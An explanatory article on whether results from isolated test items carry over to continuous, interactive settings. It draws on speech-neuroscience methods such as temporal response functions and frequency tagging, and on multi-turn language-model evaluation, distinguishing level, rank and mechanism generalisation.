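# Do Test Scores Predict Behaviour in Long Conversations? Evidence from Speech Neuroscience and Language Models

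## What does it mean for a test score to predict behaviour in conversation?

Speech neuroscience studies how the brain turns sound into meaning. The evaluation of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, measures how well they do what people ask of them. In much of their work, researchers in both fields present and score items one at a time, such as a syllable, a word or a question. But everyday speech is continuous, and people use chatbots in long exchanges, so researchers want to know whether results from isolated items hold in longer and freer settings, and the answer depends a good deal on what "hold" means.

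A listener in a laboratory might hear the syllable "ba" a hundred times while electrodes on her scalp record her brain's electrical activity. At dinner with a friend that evening, she hears "ba" only occasionally, at the start of words like "bargain" or "banana" that she is trying to understand, and the friend will react to whatever she says next.

Language models can be tested in a similar pair of situations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits existing test questions into short messages. One question asks when a boy called Jay will have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that sees the whole problem can work out that 8 melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay needs to get ready, and four more messages supply the details,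 with the melting last. After the fourth message, the details given so far lead to an answer of three hours. A model that gives this answer has calculated correctly but will have to correct it after the fifth message. Evaluators call the version with one prompt and one reply single-turn. A multi-turn test has several exchanges, in which later replies depend on earlier ones.

### From single sounds to conversation

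The "ba" and dinner examples differ in two ways. The review *Speech Neurophysiology in Realistic Contexts* (Di Liberto and Ip, 2025) separates these differences by arranging speech experiments along two dimensions. It judges the field's move towards live interaction to be partly hype and partly a leap forward.

One dimension is how continuous the speech material is, from isolated syllables and words to continuous speech such as an audiobook or a podcast. In continuous speech, sounds and words follow one another without breaks added by the experimenter.

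Isolated items let the researcher fix everything except the property under study. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* describes the usual way to find which parts of the brain respond to words for actions, which is to compare the response to action words with the response to object words of similar length and frequency. If part of the brain responds more strongly to the action words, the researcher concludes that it has a role in processing them. An isolated syllable gives even more control, because it has no grammar or meaning that could affect the result. But Di Liberto and Ip warn that separating a process from everything that normally accompanies it can produce a situation so unusual that the brain handles it in an unusual way. Naturalistic material is closer to everyday use, but its properties vary together, so any response may have several causes.

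Many experiments fall between these ends. Researchers have long measured responses to particular words within sentences. They also use frequency tagging, in which words follow one another without pauses, in a strict rhythm. Syllables might arrive four times a second, words twice and phrases once, so brain activity at each rate points to a different level of linguistic structure. The speech is continuous but its rhythm is unnatural, and Di Liberto and Ip place the method one step short of audiobooks.

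The other dimension is social. A person at the low end listens alone, typically in a dark, soundproof room, to speech that isn't adapted to her. Conversations between two people come further along, then larger groups, then the "cocktail party", where several groups talk at once. *An Active-Inference Approach to Second-Person Neuroscience* places the important change at the point when the participant stops being an observer and becomes someone another person can address in real time.

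Continuity and interactivity are independent. A game in which two players answer each other with single words is interactive, although its material is discrete. An audiobook is continuous but not interactive, because the listener can't change what comes next. Recorded dialogue is easy to misclassify as interactive because it contains a conversation, but the participant only overhears it. An experimenter who replaces the syllable "ba" with a live chat therefore changes both dimensions at once, and a difference in the results could come from either.

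Interaction matters for prediction because what a person says in a conversation affects what they hear next. Zrenner, Belardinelli and colleagues (2016), in *Closed-Loop Neuroscience and Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation*, call an experiment closed-loop when the brain's output affects its future input. Conversation is closed-loop in this sense. In an open-loop experiment, such as one where participants listen to a recording, the researcher fixes the stimuli in advance and the participants' responses don't affect them.

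Some closed loops are much simpler than others. A machine might deliver a pulse to the brain whenever it detects a certain brain rhythm. The brain then affects its own input, but the machine has no changing state of its own, so the brain's activity fully determines what comes next. A friend at dinner, by contrast, has memories and moods that change during the conversation. Zrenner and colleagues argue that when the surroundings have a changing state like this, a causal explanation of the exchange must include them as well as the brain. This makes a conversation hard to predict from a test, which describes only one of the two parties the conversation depends on.

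A person who talks is active as well as in a closed loop, and activity alone can change neural responses. *Naturalistic neuroscience and virtual reality* describes experiments in which mice moved on a treadmill while they watched visual stimuli. Movement substantially changed the responses of neurons in the visual cortex even when the treadmill had no effect on what the mice saw. A comparison between talking and silent listening therefore mixes the effects of activity with those of the closed loop.

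### What the instruments record

The choice of experiment depends partly on the recording method. *Linguistics and human brain* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) compares the main methods. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the weak electric fields produced when large groups of neurons fire together. It tracks changes from one millisecond to the next, but the skull and scalp blur the signal, so researchers can locate its source only to within centimetres.

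Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the same kind of activity produces. It is as fast as EEG and usually better at locating a source, because bone and skin hardly distort magnetic fields. The equipment is expensive, and it detects activity in the folds of the brain's surface far better than on the ridges between them.

Intracranial recording puts electrodes inside the skull, either in a sheet on the brain's surface or on thin probes that reach into it. It is precise to the millimetre and to less than a millisecond. Surgeons implant these electrodes for medical reasons, often to plan epilepsy surgery, so the participants are patients and the electrodes cover only part of the brain.

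Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It locates activity to the millimetre across the whole brain, including deep structures. But the signal usually peaks six to eight seconds after the neurons fire, and in that time a speaker can say fifteen words or more.

The experiment repeats "ba" a hundred times because the EEG response to a single syllable is tiny compared with the brain's other activity. Researchers line up the recordings at the moment each syllable began and average them, so that activity unrelated to the syllable tends to cancel out. If the unrelated activity is random, it shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so a hundred repetitions cut it to a tenth. The resulting average electrical response to repeated events of one kind is called an event-related potential (ERP). People in conversation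 do not repeat the same thing a hundred times, and Di Liberto and Ip note that methods for analysing continuous speech became established only in recent years.

### How a language model replies

A language model calculates how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as *P*(*w*<sub>n+1</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub> … *w*<sub>n</sub>), the conditional probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

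A chat typically opens with the developer's instructions, followed by the user's messages and the model's replies in turn. The history is all the text the model has received in the conversation so far, including its own replies. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes how each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. Anthropic's current models accept up to a million tokens, and when a conversation nears the limit, the software can replace the earlier parts with a summary.

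By default, the model's programming interface keeps nothing between requests. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer's program sends the full conversation every time, and the earlier replies in it need not have come from the model. A researcher can therefore write a mistake into the history to see how the model responds, or give several models exactly the same history, neither of which is possible with a person's memory of a conversation.

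Because each token comes from a random draw, the same history can lead to different replies. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model that works only from the visible text has settled on nothing. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the player has the software regenerate the final reply, the model may name a different object that fits them equally well. (The game is also interactive while using mostly one-word answers, like the word game above.)

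If the model wrote "three hours" after the fourth message of the snowball problem, its next input contains that answer along with the news about melting. The single-turn version includes no earlier answer. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that map an input to an output in one step, such as spam filters, from systems whose intermediate results can influence what they do later. A language model can be either kind, depending on how people use it.

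### Three kinds of prediction

A test result is usually a capability score, such as the share of items a model gets right. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a score measures at best how a model performs on one dataset and one problem. Any broader conclusion needs further assumptions, which depend on the conclusion being drawn.

Level prediction uses performance in one setting to estimate how well a person or model will do in another, while rank prediction uses it to estimate which person or model will do better there. Either is possible without the other, as these invented scores for three models show.

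| Model | Single-turn test | Conversation: all lose 30 points | Conversation: order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 90 |
| Mean | 80 | 50 | 80 |

If every model loses 30 points, predicting that A will score 90 in conversation is wrong by 30 points, but a company that chose A for its test score still has the best of the three. If the order reverses, the mean stays at 80, so someone who looked only at averages would notice no change, even though the company would now have the worst model.

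Real results are seldom this clear-cut. A simple way to measure rank prediction is to take every pair of models and count how often the one that does better on the test also does better in conversation. All three pairs agree when every model loses 30 points, and none agree when the order reverses. Guessing would get about half right. Level prediction is possible even when the two scores differ. If every model lost 30 points, we could predict a conversation score by subtracting 30 from the test score, but only after someone had measured both settings, and only if the next model lost 30 points too.

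The same split appears in real data when the judge changes and the task stays the same. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real scientific requests, used three language models to judge 1,602 attempts. The judges ranked them in nearly the same order, with an agreement coefficient of 0.955, where 1 would mean an identical order. But they disagreed about level. Two judges put two of the nine models above 8 on the scoring scale, while the third gave no model an average higher than 7.90. The order was therefore reliable, but the scores did not settle how many models were good enough.

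Mechanism generalisation means that a process identified in one setting also operates in another. It concerns how something happens, not how well anyone performs. For example, if listeners show a larger brain response to unexpected words than to expected ones, both in isolated sentences and in stories, the mechanism generalises. Level prediction would still fail if the response were half as large in stories, and rank prediction would fail if the people with the largest response to sentences had the smallest response to stories. Rank prediction can also succeed without mechanism generalisation. One model may beat another both on a test and in conversation because its developer trained it on more data, even if the two tasks draw on different processes inside it.

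Neuroscientists have mostly studied mechanism generalisation. *Keep it real*, an essay on experimental control, describes the usual view that theories come from controlled experiments and that naturalistic ones are an inconvenient but necessary place to check them. This view rests on the assumption that the brain follows rules which researchers can isolate in the laboratory and then extend to ordinary life. The essay questions that assumption because influences studied one at a time may interact when they occur together. Di Liberto and Ip's review also concerns this kind of generalisation, asking how far earlier findings extend to more realistic listening.

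People who evaluate models have mostly studied level and rank. Two basic questions about a model intended for real use, according to Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, are whether it is good enough and whether it is better than some alternative. Predicting level helps answer the first question, and predicting rank helps answer the second. For image classifiers, rank predictions have been more reliable than level predictions. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how researchers built a deliberately different counterpart to ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled pictures, and trained the well-known models on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order on both datasets, whereas accuracy figures generally do not carry over, even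 between similar datasets.

The essay adds that this stability does not extend to the tests now common for language models, which combine many tasks into one ranking. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) likewise report in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that existing tests rank models in contradictory ways, even when the tests are meant to measure similar skills. So a model's rank can depend on the choice of test even when all the tests are single-turn.

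## How is the brain's response to continuous speech measured?

Researchers usually measure the brain's response to isolated syllables by averaging. Averaging works badly for testing whether the same response occurs during a story, because each sound arrives before the response to the last one has ended. Most of the methods below use some form of regression instead.

### Averaging and overlap

An ERP rests on the assumption that the brain responds to each repetition in the same way, so that averaging keeps the response while unrelated activity cancels out. The remaining noise falls with the square root of the number of repetitions, so halving it takes four times as many. *The Multivariate Temporal Response Function (mTRF) Toolbox* (Crosse, Di Liberto and colleagues, 2016) puts the usual number of repetitions at several hundred.

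This reasoning fails when responses overlap. A typical ERP lasts more than 600 ms, according to *Brain responses vary in duration-modeling strategies and challenges*. At four syllables a second, two more syllables have begun by then. If they always come at the same intervals, averaging does not cancel out the responses to them, and the average remains a mixture of responses to several syllables however many repetitions the experimenter adds.

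Overlap can also create false differences between conditions. *Unfold* (Ehinger and Dimigen, 2019) simulates an experiment in which people press a button to classify pictures as faces or houses. They press faster for faces, so activity from the button press overlaps more with the response to a face than to a house. The average responses to faces and houses then differ partly because of this timing, rather than how the brain processes faces. Experimenters can avoid the problem by leaving a long gap after each item, but they can't do this after every syllable and still study continuous speech.

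### The temporal response function

A temporal response function (TRF) is a set of regression weights that describe how a feature of continuous speech affects brain activity at successive delays. A common choice of feature is the envelope, the rise and fall in the strength of the sound. Let *s*(*t*) be the envelope at time *t* and *r*(*t*) the signal at one electrode. If the brain responded only once, 100 ms after each sound and in proportion to its strength, *r*(*t*) would equal *w*(100) × *s*(*t* − 100). The real response lasts several hundred milliseconds, so the model has a term for each delay:

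*r*(*t*) = Σ<sub>τ</sub> *w*(τ) *s*(*t* − τ) + ε(*t*)

The weight *w*(100) is the change in the signal 100 ms after the envelope rises by one unit, and ε(*t*) is the part of the signal the model does not explain.

A small example shows how this separates overlapping responses. Suppose the brain responds to a tone with +4 units after 100 ms and −2 units after 200 ms. Suppose also that two identical tones begin at 0 and 100 ms, and that there is no noise.

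| Time | From the tone at 0 ms | From the tone at 100 ms | Recorded signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 200 ms | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| 300 ms | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Averaging the signal over the two tones gives the wrong answer. At 100 ms after each tone, the signal is 4 for the first tone and 2 for the second, so the mean is 3 and the early response looks too small. At 200 ms, the values are 2 and −2, so the mean is 0 and the late response disappears.

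Regression treats each row as an equation with two unknowns. The equations are *w*(100) = 4, *w*(100) + *w*(200) = 2 and *w*(200) = −2, and solving them gives the true response. In a real recording, no set of weights satisfies every equation because of noise, so researchers choose the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors.

Researchers use matrices to solve thousands of such equations at once. The column **r** holds the recorded signal, the column **w** holds the weights, and each row of **S** holds the envelope's values at the chosen delays before one moment. For the two tones, the rows of **S** are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The squared error is smallest where its derivative with respect to **w** is zero, which gives **S**ᵀ**Sw** = **S**ᵀ**r**, so **w** = (**S**ᵀ**S**)⁻¹**S**ᵀ**r**.

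Here **S**ᵀ**r** is (6, 0). Dividing it by the number of tones gives (3, 0), the same as the average. The matrix **S**ᵀ**S** has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), with the 1s appearing because one tone followed another by 100 ms. Multiplying **S**ᵀ**r** by the inverse of this matrix corrects for that overlap and gives (4, −2).

Speech adds a difficulty, because its envelope changes gradually and the columns of **S** for neighbouring delays are nearly the same. Many sets of weights then fit the recording almost equally well, and a little noise can push one weight far up and its neighbour far down. Ridge regression discourages this by adding a penalty to the squared error, equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. The estimate becomes:

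**w** = (**S**ᵀ**S** + λ**I**)⁻¹**S**ᵀ**r**

**I** is the identity matrix, so the formula adds λ to each entry on the diagonal of **S**ᵀ**S**. With λ = 1, the estimate for the two tones shrinks from (4, −2) to (2.25, −0.75). The new estimate is less accurate because the example has no noise. In a noisy recording, shrinking the weights can remove more error than it adds.

Both tones in the example produce the same response. Suppose instead that a click always comes 100 ms before a beep, and that each produces a different response. The signal 200 ms after the click is then the late response to the click plus the early response to the beep, and we can't tell from the data how much each contributes. A few trials with a longer gap would let us separate the two. Ehinger and Dimigen therefore require the timing or order of events to vary, as it does in natural speech.

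The method also assumes that overlapping responses add up, and that the interval between two events doesn't change the response to either. Electric fields add up, but the brain may well respond differently to a sound that comes soon after another. The response also isn't strictly proportional to the sound. *Cortical Tracking of Complex Sound Envelopes* reports better predictions of new EEG when the TRF can vary with the sound's intensity.

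Researchers can capture some of these departures by transforming the feature before the regression. *Eelbrain, a Python toolkit for time-continuous analysis with temporal response functions* gives the example of a feature that marks sudden increases in sound, to which the auditory cortex is especially sensitive.

### Predicting new recordings

A TRF can fit the noise in a recording along with the brain's response, so researchers test it on data they did not use to estimate it. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* (Crosse, Zuk and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps for a hypothetical experiment in which people hear 30 minutes of a Sherlock Holmes story in 15 passages. The researchers set three passages aside. They use the other 12 to choose λ, repeatedly fitting the model to 11 of them and predicting the EEG for the one left out. They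 then fit the model to all 12 with the best λ, predict the EEG for the three unused passages and correlate the predicted signals with the recorded ones.

Ordinary significance tests for a correlation assume that the samples are independent, but each moment of EEG resembles the one before it. Crosse and colleagues instead estimate the correlation expected by chance by repeatedly pairing the EEG with the wrong speech passages. If the real correlation is higher than nearly all of the mismatched ones, the brain activity is statistically related to the speech. Researchers call this relation neural tracking, whatever its cause.

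For a single EEG electrode, the correlation is usually below 0.1. A correlation of 0.05 means that the model accounts for only 0.25% of the variation in the signal. However, most of the EEG signal is unrelated to the speech, and no model of the speech could predict that part. In simulations, Crosse and colleagues made the noise between a hundred and a hundred thousand times as powerful as the response. At the lowest of these noise levels, a model with exactly the right weights would reach a correlation of only about 0.1, so a correlation of 0.05 could be half the maximum possible.

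A correlation above chance can still come from a bad model. The same 2021 guide uses EEG from 20 people who listened to piano melodies by Bach. When the range of values for λ was too narrow, the mean correlation was about 0.025, significantly above zero, but the estimated response was slow and seemed to begin before the sound. A wider range raised the correlation to about 0.06 and gave a faster response, like those in earlier studies.

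Too little data causes similar problems. The guide recommends at least 10 to 20 minutes of recording for each condition. When Crosse and colleagues cut one speech recording from 15 minutes to 30 seconds, the score from choosing λ went up, but the score on unused data went down. This example is a good reason not to report the score from the data used to choose λ, which their 2016 paper had allowed.

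Researchers can also run the regression in reverse and reconstruct the envelope from all the electrodes together. This usually gives higher correlations than predicting the brain response, because combining electrodes can reduce the effect of their noise and the envelope is noise-free. A reconstruction correlation of 0.15 is therefore not evidence of stronger tracking than a prediction correlation of 0.05.

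### Several features at once

Speech has many properties besides its envelope, and the model can include them together by adding more columns to **S**:

*r*(*t*) = Σ<sub>f</sub> Σ<sub>τ</sub> *w*<sub>f</sub>(τ) *s*<sub>f</sub>(*t* − τ) + ε(*t*)

Each feature *f* has its own set of weights. A feature for phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another, can be 1 whenever a certain kind of phoneme begins and 0 otherwise. The feature for word surprise, or surprisal, has a spike at the start of each word. The spike's height is −log₂ *P*, where *P* is the probability a language model assigned to the word based on the words before it. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3.

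Researchers can also use a language model's embeddings as features. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with similar uses have similar lists. Each number becomes a separate feature, so a list of 300 numbers at 40 delays needs 12,000 weights for every electrode. Researchers then need more data, a stronger penalty or a shorter list.

To test what a feature adds, researchers compare a model that includes it with one that leaves it out. Suppose the envelope alone gives a correlation of 0.050, phonemes alone give 0.046 and both together give 0.054. Phonemes then add 0.004 to the envelope, and the envelope adds 0.008 to phonemes, so what the two features can predict mostly overlaps. Researchers then check whether the gain is consistent across listeners. Even a useless feature nearly always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, but it tends to make predictions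 on new data slightly worse. A consistent gain on new data is therefore informative, although researchers dispute how to interpret it when features are correlated.

The comparison also depends on the penalty, λ. A value that suits the envelope can be too strong for phonemes, which would hide any real contribution they make, so Crosse and colleagues suggest a separate λ for each group of features. *Electrophysiological Indices of Hierarchical Speech Processing Differentially Reflect the Comprehension of Speech* instead fits a separate model to each of five features, then correlates one model's predictions with the recorded EEG while controlling for the predictions of the other four.

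### Frequency tagging

Regression works best with irregular speech, and a perfectly regular stimulus can give ambiguous weights. Frequency tagging relies on regularity. In a 2016 experiment, Nai Ding and colleagues played Mandarin sentences at a steady four syllables a second. Each sentence had a two-syllable noun phrase and a two-syllable verb phrase, so phrases came twice a second and sentences once. A computer generated every syllable separately, so the sound gave no cue to where a phrase or sentence began.

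Ding and colleagues recorded the listeners with MEG and calculated how strongly their brain activity varied at each frequency. Mandarin speakers had peaks at four, two and one cycles a second. English speakers who knew no Mandarin had only the peak at four, so the slower peaks depended on knowing the language.

As with isolated syllables, the experimenter controls the timing exactly. The response falls in a few narrow frequency bands, while unrelated brain activity spreads over many frequencies. A peak at one cycle a second shows the strength of a response to sentences but, unlike a TRF, doesn't show how that response changes over time.

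### Word responses in a story

Another option is to analyse a fixed period after each word, as in an ERP, but use regression instead of averaging. *Electrophysiology Reveals the Neural Dynamics of Naturalistic Auditory Language Processing* (Alday, Schlesewsky and Bornkessel-Schlesewsky, 2017) uses this method to study the N400, a negative voltage that peaks about 400 ms after a word begins. The N400 is larger for rare or unexpected words, and researchers link it to how the brain processes meaning.

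One study recorded EEG from 52 German speakers who listened to a 23-minute story. Ordinary averages looked uninterpretable because words differed in length, which blurred the response, and because earlier words had affected the signal, so the averages for common and rare words already differed when the word began. Alday (2019), in *M/EEG analysis of naturalistic stories*, describes variation in the length of words and phrases as a general problem, because it can easily overwhelm methods with such fine time resolution.

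Alday and colleagues measured the mean voltage at three electrodes from 300 to 500 ms after each of 1,682 content words. They chose this period from earlier studies so that their own data could not influence the choice. They then analysed the voltages with mixed-effects regression, which estimates effects common to all participants while allowing for differences between them. Their model had a separate baseline voltage for each participant, and its common effects included the word's frequency in German and its position in the story.

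The voltage was more negative for rarer words, as earlier N400 research predicts. It fell by 0.02 microvolts for each step on a scale of rarity, while the voltages for single words had a standard deviation of about 12 microvolts. An effect this small was detectable only because there were so many words, and the evidence for it is modest. The estimate was 2.2 times its standard error, and the statistical model treated the three neighbouring electrodes as separate observations although they record nearly the same signal, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

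Alday and colleagues also conclude that word frequency mattered less as the story went on. But their coefficient for this change has the same sign as the frequency effect, which implies that the difference between the brain's responses to common and rare words grew.

A further analysis of 443 noun phrases found a more negative voltage when the object came before the subject. It did not find the overall difference between nouns for living and non-living things that earlier experiments with single sentences had reported. This may be because only four of the story's clearly marked non-living objects came before the subject, while 89 came after it. Experimenters who write their own sentences can make these numbers equal.

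The method doesn't model overlap between the responses to nearby words, so some of the voltage after a word may be a response to its neighbours. Ehinger and Dimigen's software combines the two approaches by using word properties as predictors and correcting for overlapping responses in the same regression.

### Measuring understanding

All these methods relate brain activity to the speech, but a listener's brain can track speech she doesn't understand. Researchers usually check understanding by asking questions afterwards, but the answers also depend on memory, guessing and general knowledge. One score for a whole passage also can't show where the listener stopped understanding. Pausing the story to ask questions gives more detail, but *Development and Evaluation of a Realistic Audio-Visual Multi-Talker Speech Comprehension Test* notes that this disrupts the story's flow.

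Ergin, Kries and colleagues at Stanford built a slider that people move while listening to speech (*Measuring naturalistic speech comprehension in real time*, 2026). Listeners hold it between finger and thumb, and a wider gap means better understanding. They don't need to look at it, and it records its position every 4 ms.

In the first experiment, 22 of the 30 participants passed an accuracy check and were included in the analysis. They heard 125 audiobook segments at one to five times normal speed, each about 30 seconds long before it was sped up. After each segment they rated their understanding and answered a multiple-choice question, and after most segments they also wrote a summary. Slider positions fell as the speech became faster, and agreed with the ratings and summaries. Question scores added no significant information to a model that already included the ratings and summaries.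 At five times normal speed, about 980 words a minute, participants reported understanding very little but still answered more questions correctly than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They may have worked out some answers from other parts of the same book.

By two of three scoring methods, the summaries contained more from the end of a segment. People may have remembered the end better or understood it better. Slider positions also rose towards the end, so memory may not be the whole explanation.

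In a later experiment, Ergin and colleagues used a TRF to predict the slider's position from the speed of the speech and the surprisal of the words, with delays of up to five seconds to allow for slow reactions. The mean correlation between the predicted and recorded positions was 0.38, and it fell to 0.20 without surprisal. These values are much higher than those for EEG, as expected, since people move the slider deliberately to report on the speech.

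Using the slider had no significant effect on question scores, although scores were slightly lower with it and the analysis included only 26 people. A more basic limit is that the slider records how well people think they understand, so someone who confidently misunderstands a sentence would still report understanding it. The slider's close agreement with the ratings can't rule this out, because the ratings are self-reports too. Ergin and colleagues designed the slider for use with EEG and MEG but recorded no brain activity in these experiments.

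## Did continuous speech confirm what isolated sounds and words had shown?

Continuous speech mostly confirmed what isolated sounds and words had shown. Di Liberto and Ip describe the evidence from it as often confirmatory. They see its main contribution as extending earlier findings to more realistic listening, with added detail about what the brain responds to and when. But some studies that directly compared continuous speech with isolated sounds or words found that responses differed between them.

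Often one team finds an effect with syllables and another finds a similar effect with stories, using different listeners, equipment and analysis. Agreement between such studies is encouraging, but any of those differences could explain a disagreement. We learn more when the same people hear both kinds of material, or at least when researchers analyse both sets of recordings in the same way.

### Findings that carried over

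Between about 6 and 12 months, infants' hearing specialises in the language they are learning. Much of the evidence comes from isolated sounds. A typical EEG experiment repeats one syllable, such as "ba", occasionally plays "pa" instead, and checks whether the brain's response changes. If it does, the infant's brain distinguishes the two sounds. But the infant may not yet treat all the varied "b" sounds in continuous speech as one kind of sound.

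Di Liberto, Attaheri and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of the cortical encoding of phonetic features in the first year*, used nursery rhymes to look for such categories. They recorded EEG from 50 infants at 4, 7 and 11 months and analysed the 47 whose recordings were clean enough at all three ages. The infants watched videos of a woman singing or chanting 18 rhymes. The researchers fitted TRFs with acoustic features and the movement in the video, then added 14 phonetic features, such as whether a consonant is voiced or nasal. A phonetic feature has the same value however the singer pronounces the sound, so if adding these features predicted the EEG better, that would suggest the infants' brains responded to the category as well as to the acoustics.

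The improvement grew with age. In EEG between 1 and 4 Hz, it was indistinguishable from zero at 4 months and above zero at 7 and 11 months. Age explained about 11.5 per cent of the variation that remained after removing stable differences between infants. Results were similar between 4 and 8 Hz, where age explained just under 10 per cent. Tracking of the sound itself didn't grow in this way, and in the slower bands it was strongest at 4 months, so better acoustic tracking can't explain the change.

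This fits the timetable from isolated sounds except at the youngest age. Experiments with single syllables like "bif" and "bof" had reported phonetic encoding at 3 months, but there was no sign of it at 4 months with nursery rhymes. Di Liberto and colleagues suggest that the younger infants may have told the syllables apart by acoustic details alone, or that they have the categories but can use them only in a simple setting. Phonetic features also didn't improve the prediction of EEG between 4 and 8 Hz in seventeen adults who watched the same videos, although adults know the sound categories of their language. So the result at 4 months can't show that infants of that age lack the categories.

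*Top-down semantic predictions align phonetic neuronal dynamics in human superior temporal gyrus* (Orepić, Truccolo and colleagues, 2026) compared isolated words with conversation in one person. Three people with epilepsy had a grid of 100 tiny electrodes, about 4 mm across, in a part of the temporal lobe involved in both speech sounds and word meaning. One of them took part in both a word session and a conversation. In the word session, he heard nouns one at a time, each lasting half a second, and pressed a button to judge whether the thing was bigger than a foot. The researchers analysed the 400 nouns he heard only once. Two hours later he had a conversation with someone in the room, and they analysed 664 of the other person's words.

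Few neurons responded clearly to any single property of speech, so Orepić and colleagues looked at the 23 most active ones together. Their firing rates at any one moment define a point in a space with 23 dimensions, and this point traces a path in the moments after a phoneme. The researchers estimated a path for each of 32 phonemes, reduced the paths to the dimensions that captured most of the variation, and looked for combinations of dimensions along which the two sessions agreed best.

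A method that searches for agreement will find some even in random data, so the researchers repeated the search many times with shuffled data from the conversation. The real paths agreed more than the shuffled ones along the first nine dimensions, and this result held after correction for the number of tests. In both sessions, the paths for vowels also separated by tongue height about 200 ms after the sound began, and the paths for consonants separated by how the speaker produces them, for instance with a burst of air as in "b" or through the nose as in "m". The recording software picked out different neurons in the two sessions, so the similarity was in the pattern across the group.

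A simpler measure gave weaker support. The average response to phonemes peaked at about 200 and 400 ms in both sessions, but the peaks in the conversation weren't significant after statistical correction. Another participant, who only had a conversation, showed the same groupings of vowels and consonants, but at 400 to 450 ms. The third participant did only the word task. The direct evidence therefore comes from a few millimetres of one man's brain. Still, it is striking that the pattern held when the speaker, task and material all changed at once.

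### What continuous speech added

An isolated syllable has no neighbours, so it can't show how the brain processes several sounds at once. Earlier ERP research had found that the brain processes sound, then speech sounds, then meaning, in roughly that order, but it couldn't clearly separate the overlapping responses. Di Liberto and Ip cite Gwilliams and colleagues (2022), who found substantial overlap in the brain's processing of neighbouring phonemes.

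This finding raises a problem that single syllables don't. "Cat" and "tack" contain the same three phonemes in opposite orders. If the brain processes all three at once, it must also keep track of their order.

Recordings from the two conversations suggest that the timing is even more complicated. Orepić and colleagues found that responses to phonemes in different positions in a word coincided, about 400 ms after the start of the word in one participant and 250 ms in the other. If the brain responded to each phoneme after a fixed delay, responses to successive phonemes would come about 80 ms apart, the average length of a phoneme. Responses related to the word's meaning came at the same times as the phoneme responses. The researchers conclude that the brain predicts the word and then reactivates its sounds together. Two people whose timings differed by 150 ms are weak evidence for this, but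 experiments with single syllables could not have suggested it.

Continuous speech has also added to what researchers know about prediction. Earlier experiments typically broke one expectation at a time, for example by ending a sentence with a nonsensical or ungrammatical word. In a story, each phoneme is more or less predictable from the sounds before it, and each word from the words before it, so one recording can show responses to both kinds of surprisal. Di Liberto and Ip write that such studies let researchers follow predictions at several linguistic levels at the same time. They also cite evidence that predictions affect the early response to speech sounds, and that some brain activity reflects a prediction before the predicted speech arrives.

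### Recognising a word

Both kinds of surprisal concern how unexpected something was. A listener partway through a word may also be uncertain about what the word will turn out to be. Researchers call a measure of this uncertainty cohort entropy, where the cohort is the set of words that fit the sounds so far. If word *w* has probability *p*(*w*) given those sounds, the entropy is:

*H* = −Σ<sub>w</sub> *p*(*w*) log₂ *p*(*w*)

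When four equally likely words fit what a listener has heard, the entropy is 2. If the next phoneme fits only one of them, it had a probability of one quarter, so its surprisal is 2 and the entropy falls to 0. If the next phoneme fits all four, its surprisal is 0 and the entropy stays at 2. Entropy also depends on how likely each word is. If one of the four has a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy is only about 0.24.

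Researchers have often treated effects of phoneme surprisal and cohort entropy as two signs of one automatic process that runs the same way whenever someone hears a word. Gaston, Brodbeck and colleagues (2023) tested this with MEG in *Auditory Word Comprehension Is Less Incremental in Isolated Words*. Eighteen people heard a list of 1,000 unrelated words with a 267 ms pause after each. Occasionally a word appeared on a screen, and they judged whether it was related in meaning to the word they had just heard. Gaston and colleagues compared these recordings with existing ones, from the same scanner, of 12 people listening to 47 minutes of a non-fiction audiobook. For both sets of recordings, they used TRFs to measure how much each property improved the prediction of brain activity beyond the other properties in the model.

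The effect sizes below are Cohen's *d*, the average improvement divided by its standard deviation across listeners. The last column uses only enough of the audiobook to match the number of phonemes in the word list.

| Property | Isolated words | Full audiobook | Shortened audiobook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme surprisal | 1.62 | 2.14 | 1.45 |
| Cohort entropy | 0.39 | 1.72 | 1.36 |

Surprisal had a large effect in both the word list and the audiobook. Entropy had a large effect in the audiobook but no significant effect in the word list. That difference in significance alone would be weak evidence that the settings differ, because a small effect is easy to miss with 18 people. Gaston and colleagues therefore compared the settings directly by dividing the contribution of entropy by that of surprisal for each listener. The mean ratio was 0.10 for isolated words and 0.68 for the audiobook,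 a significant difference. For the shortened audiobook, it was 1.01.

Earlier studies had shown the same pattern. All four that tested for an entropy effect in continuous speech found one. Of six that used single words or short phrases, three found an effect, but none showed that it remained after accounting for surprisal.

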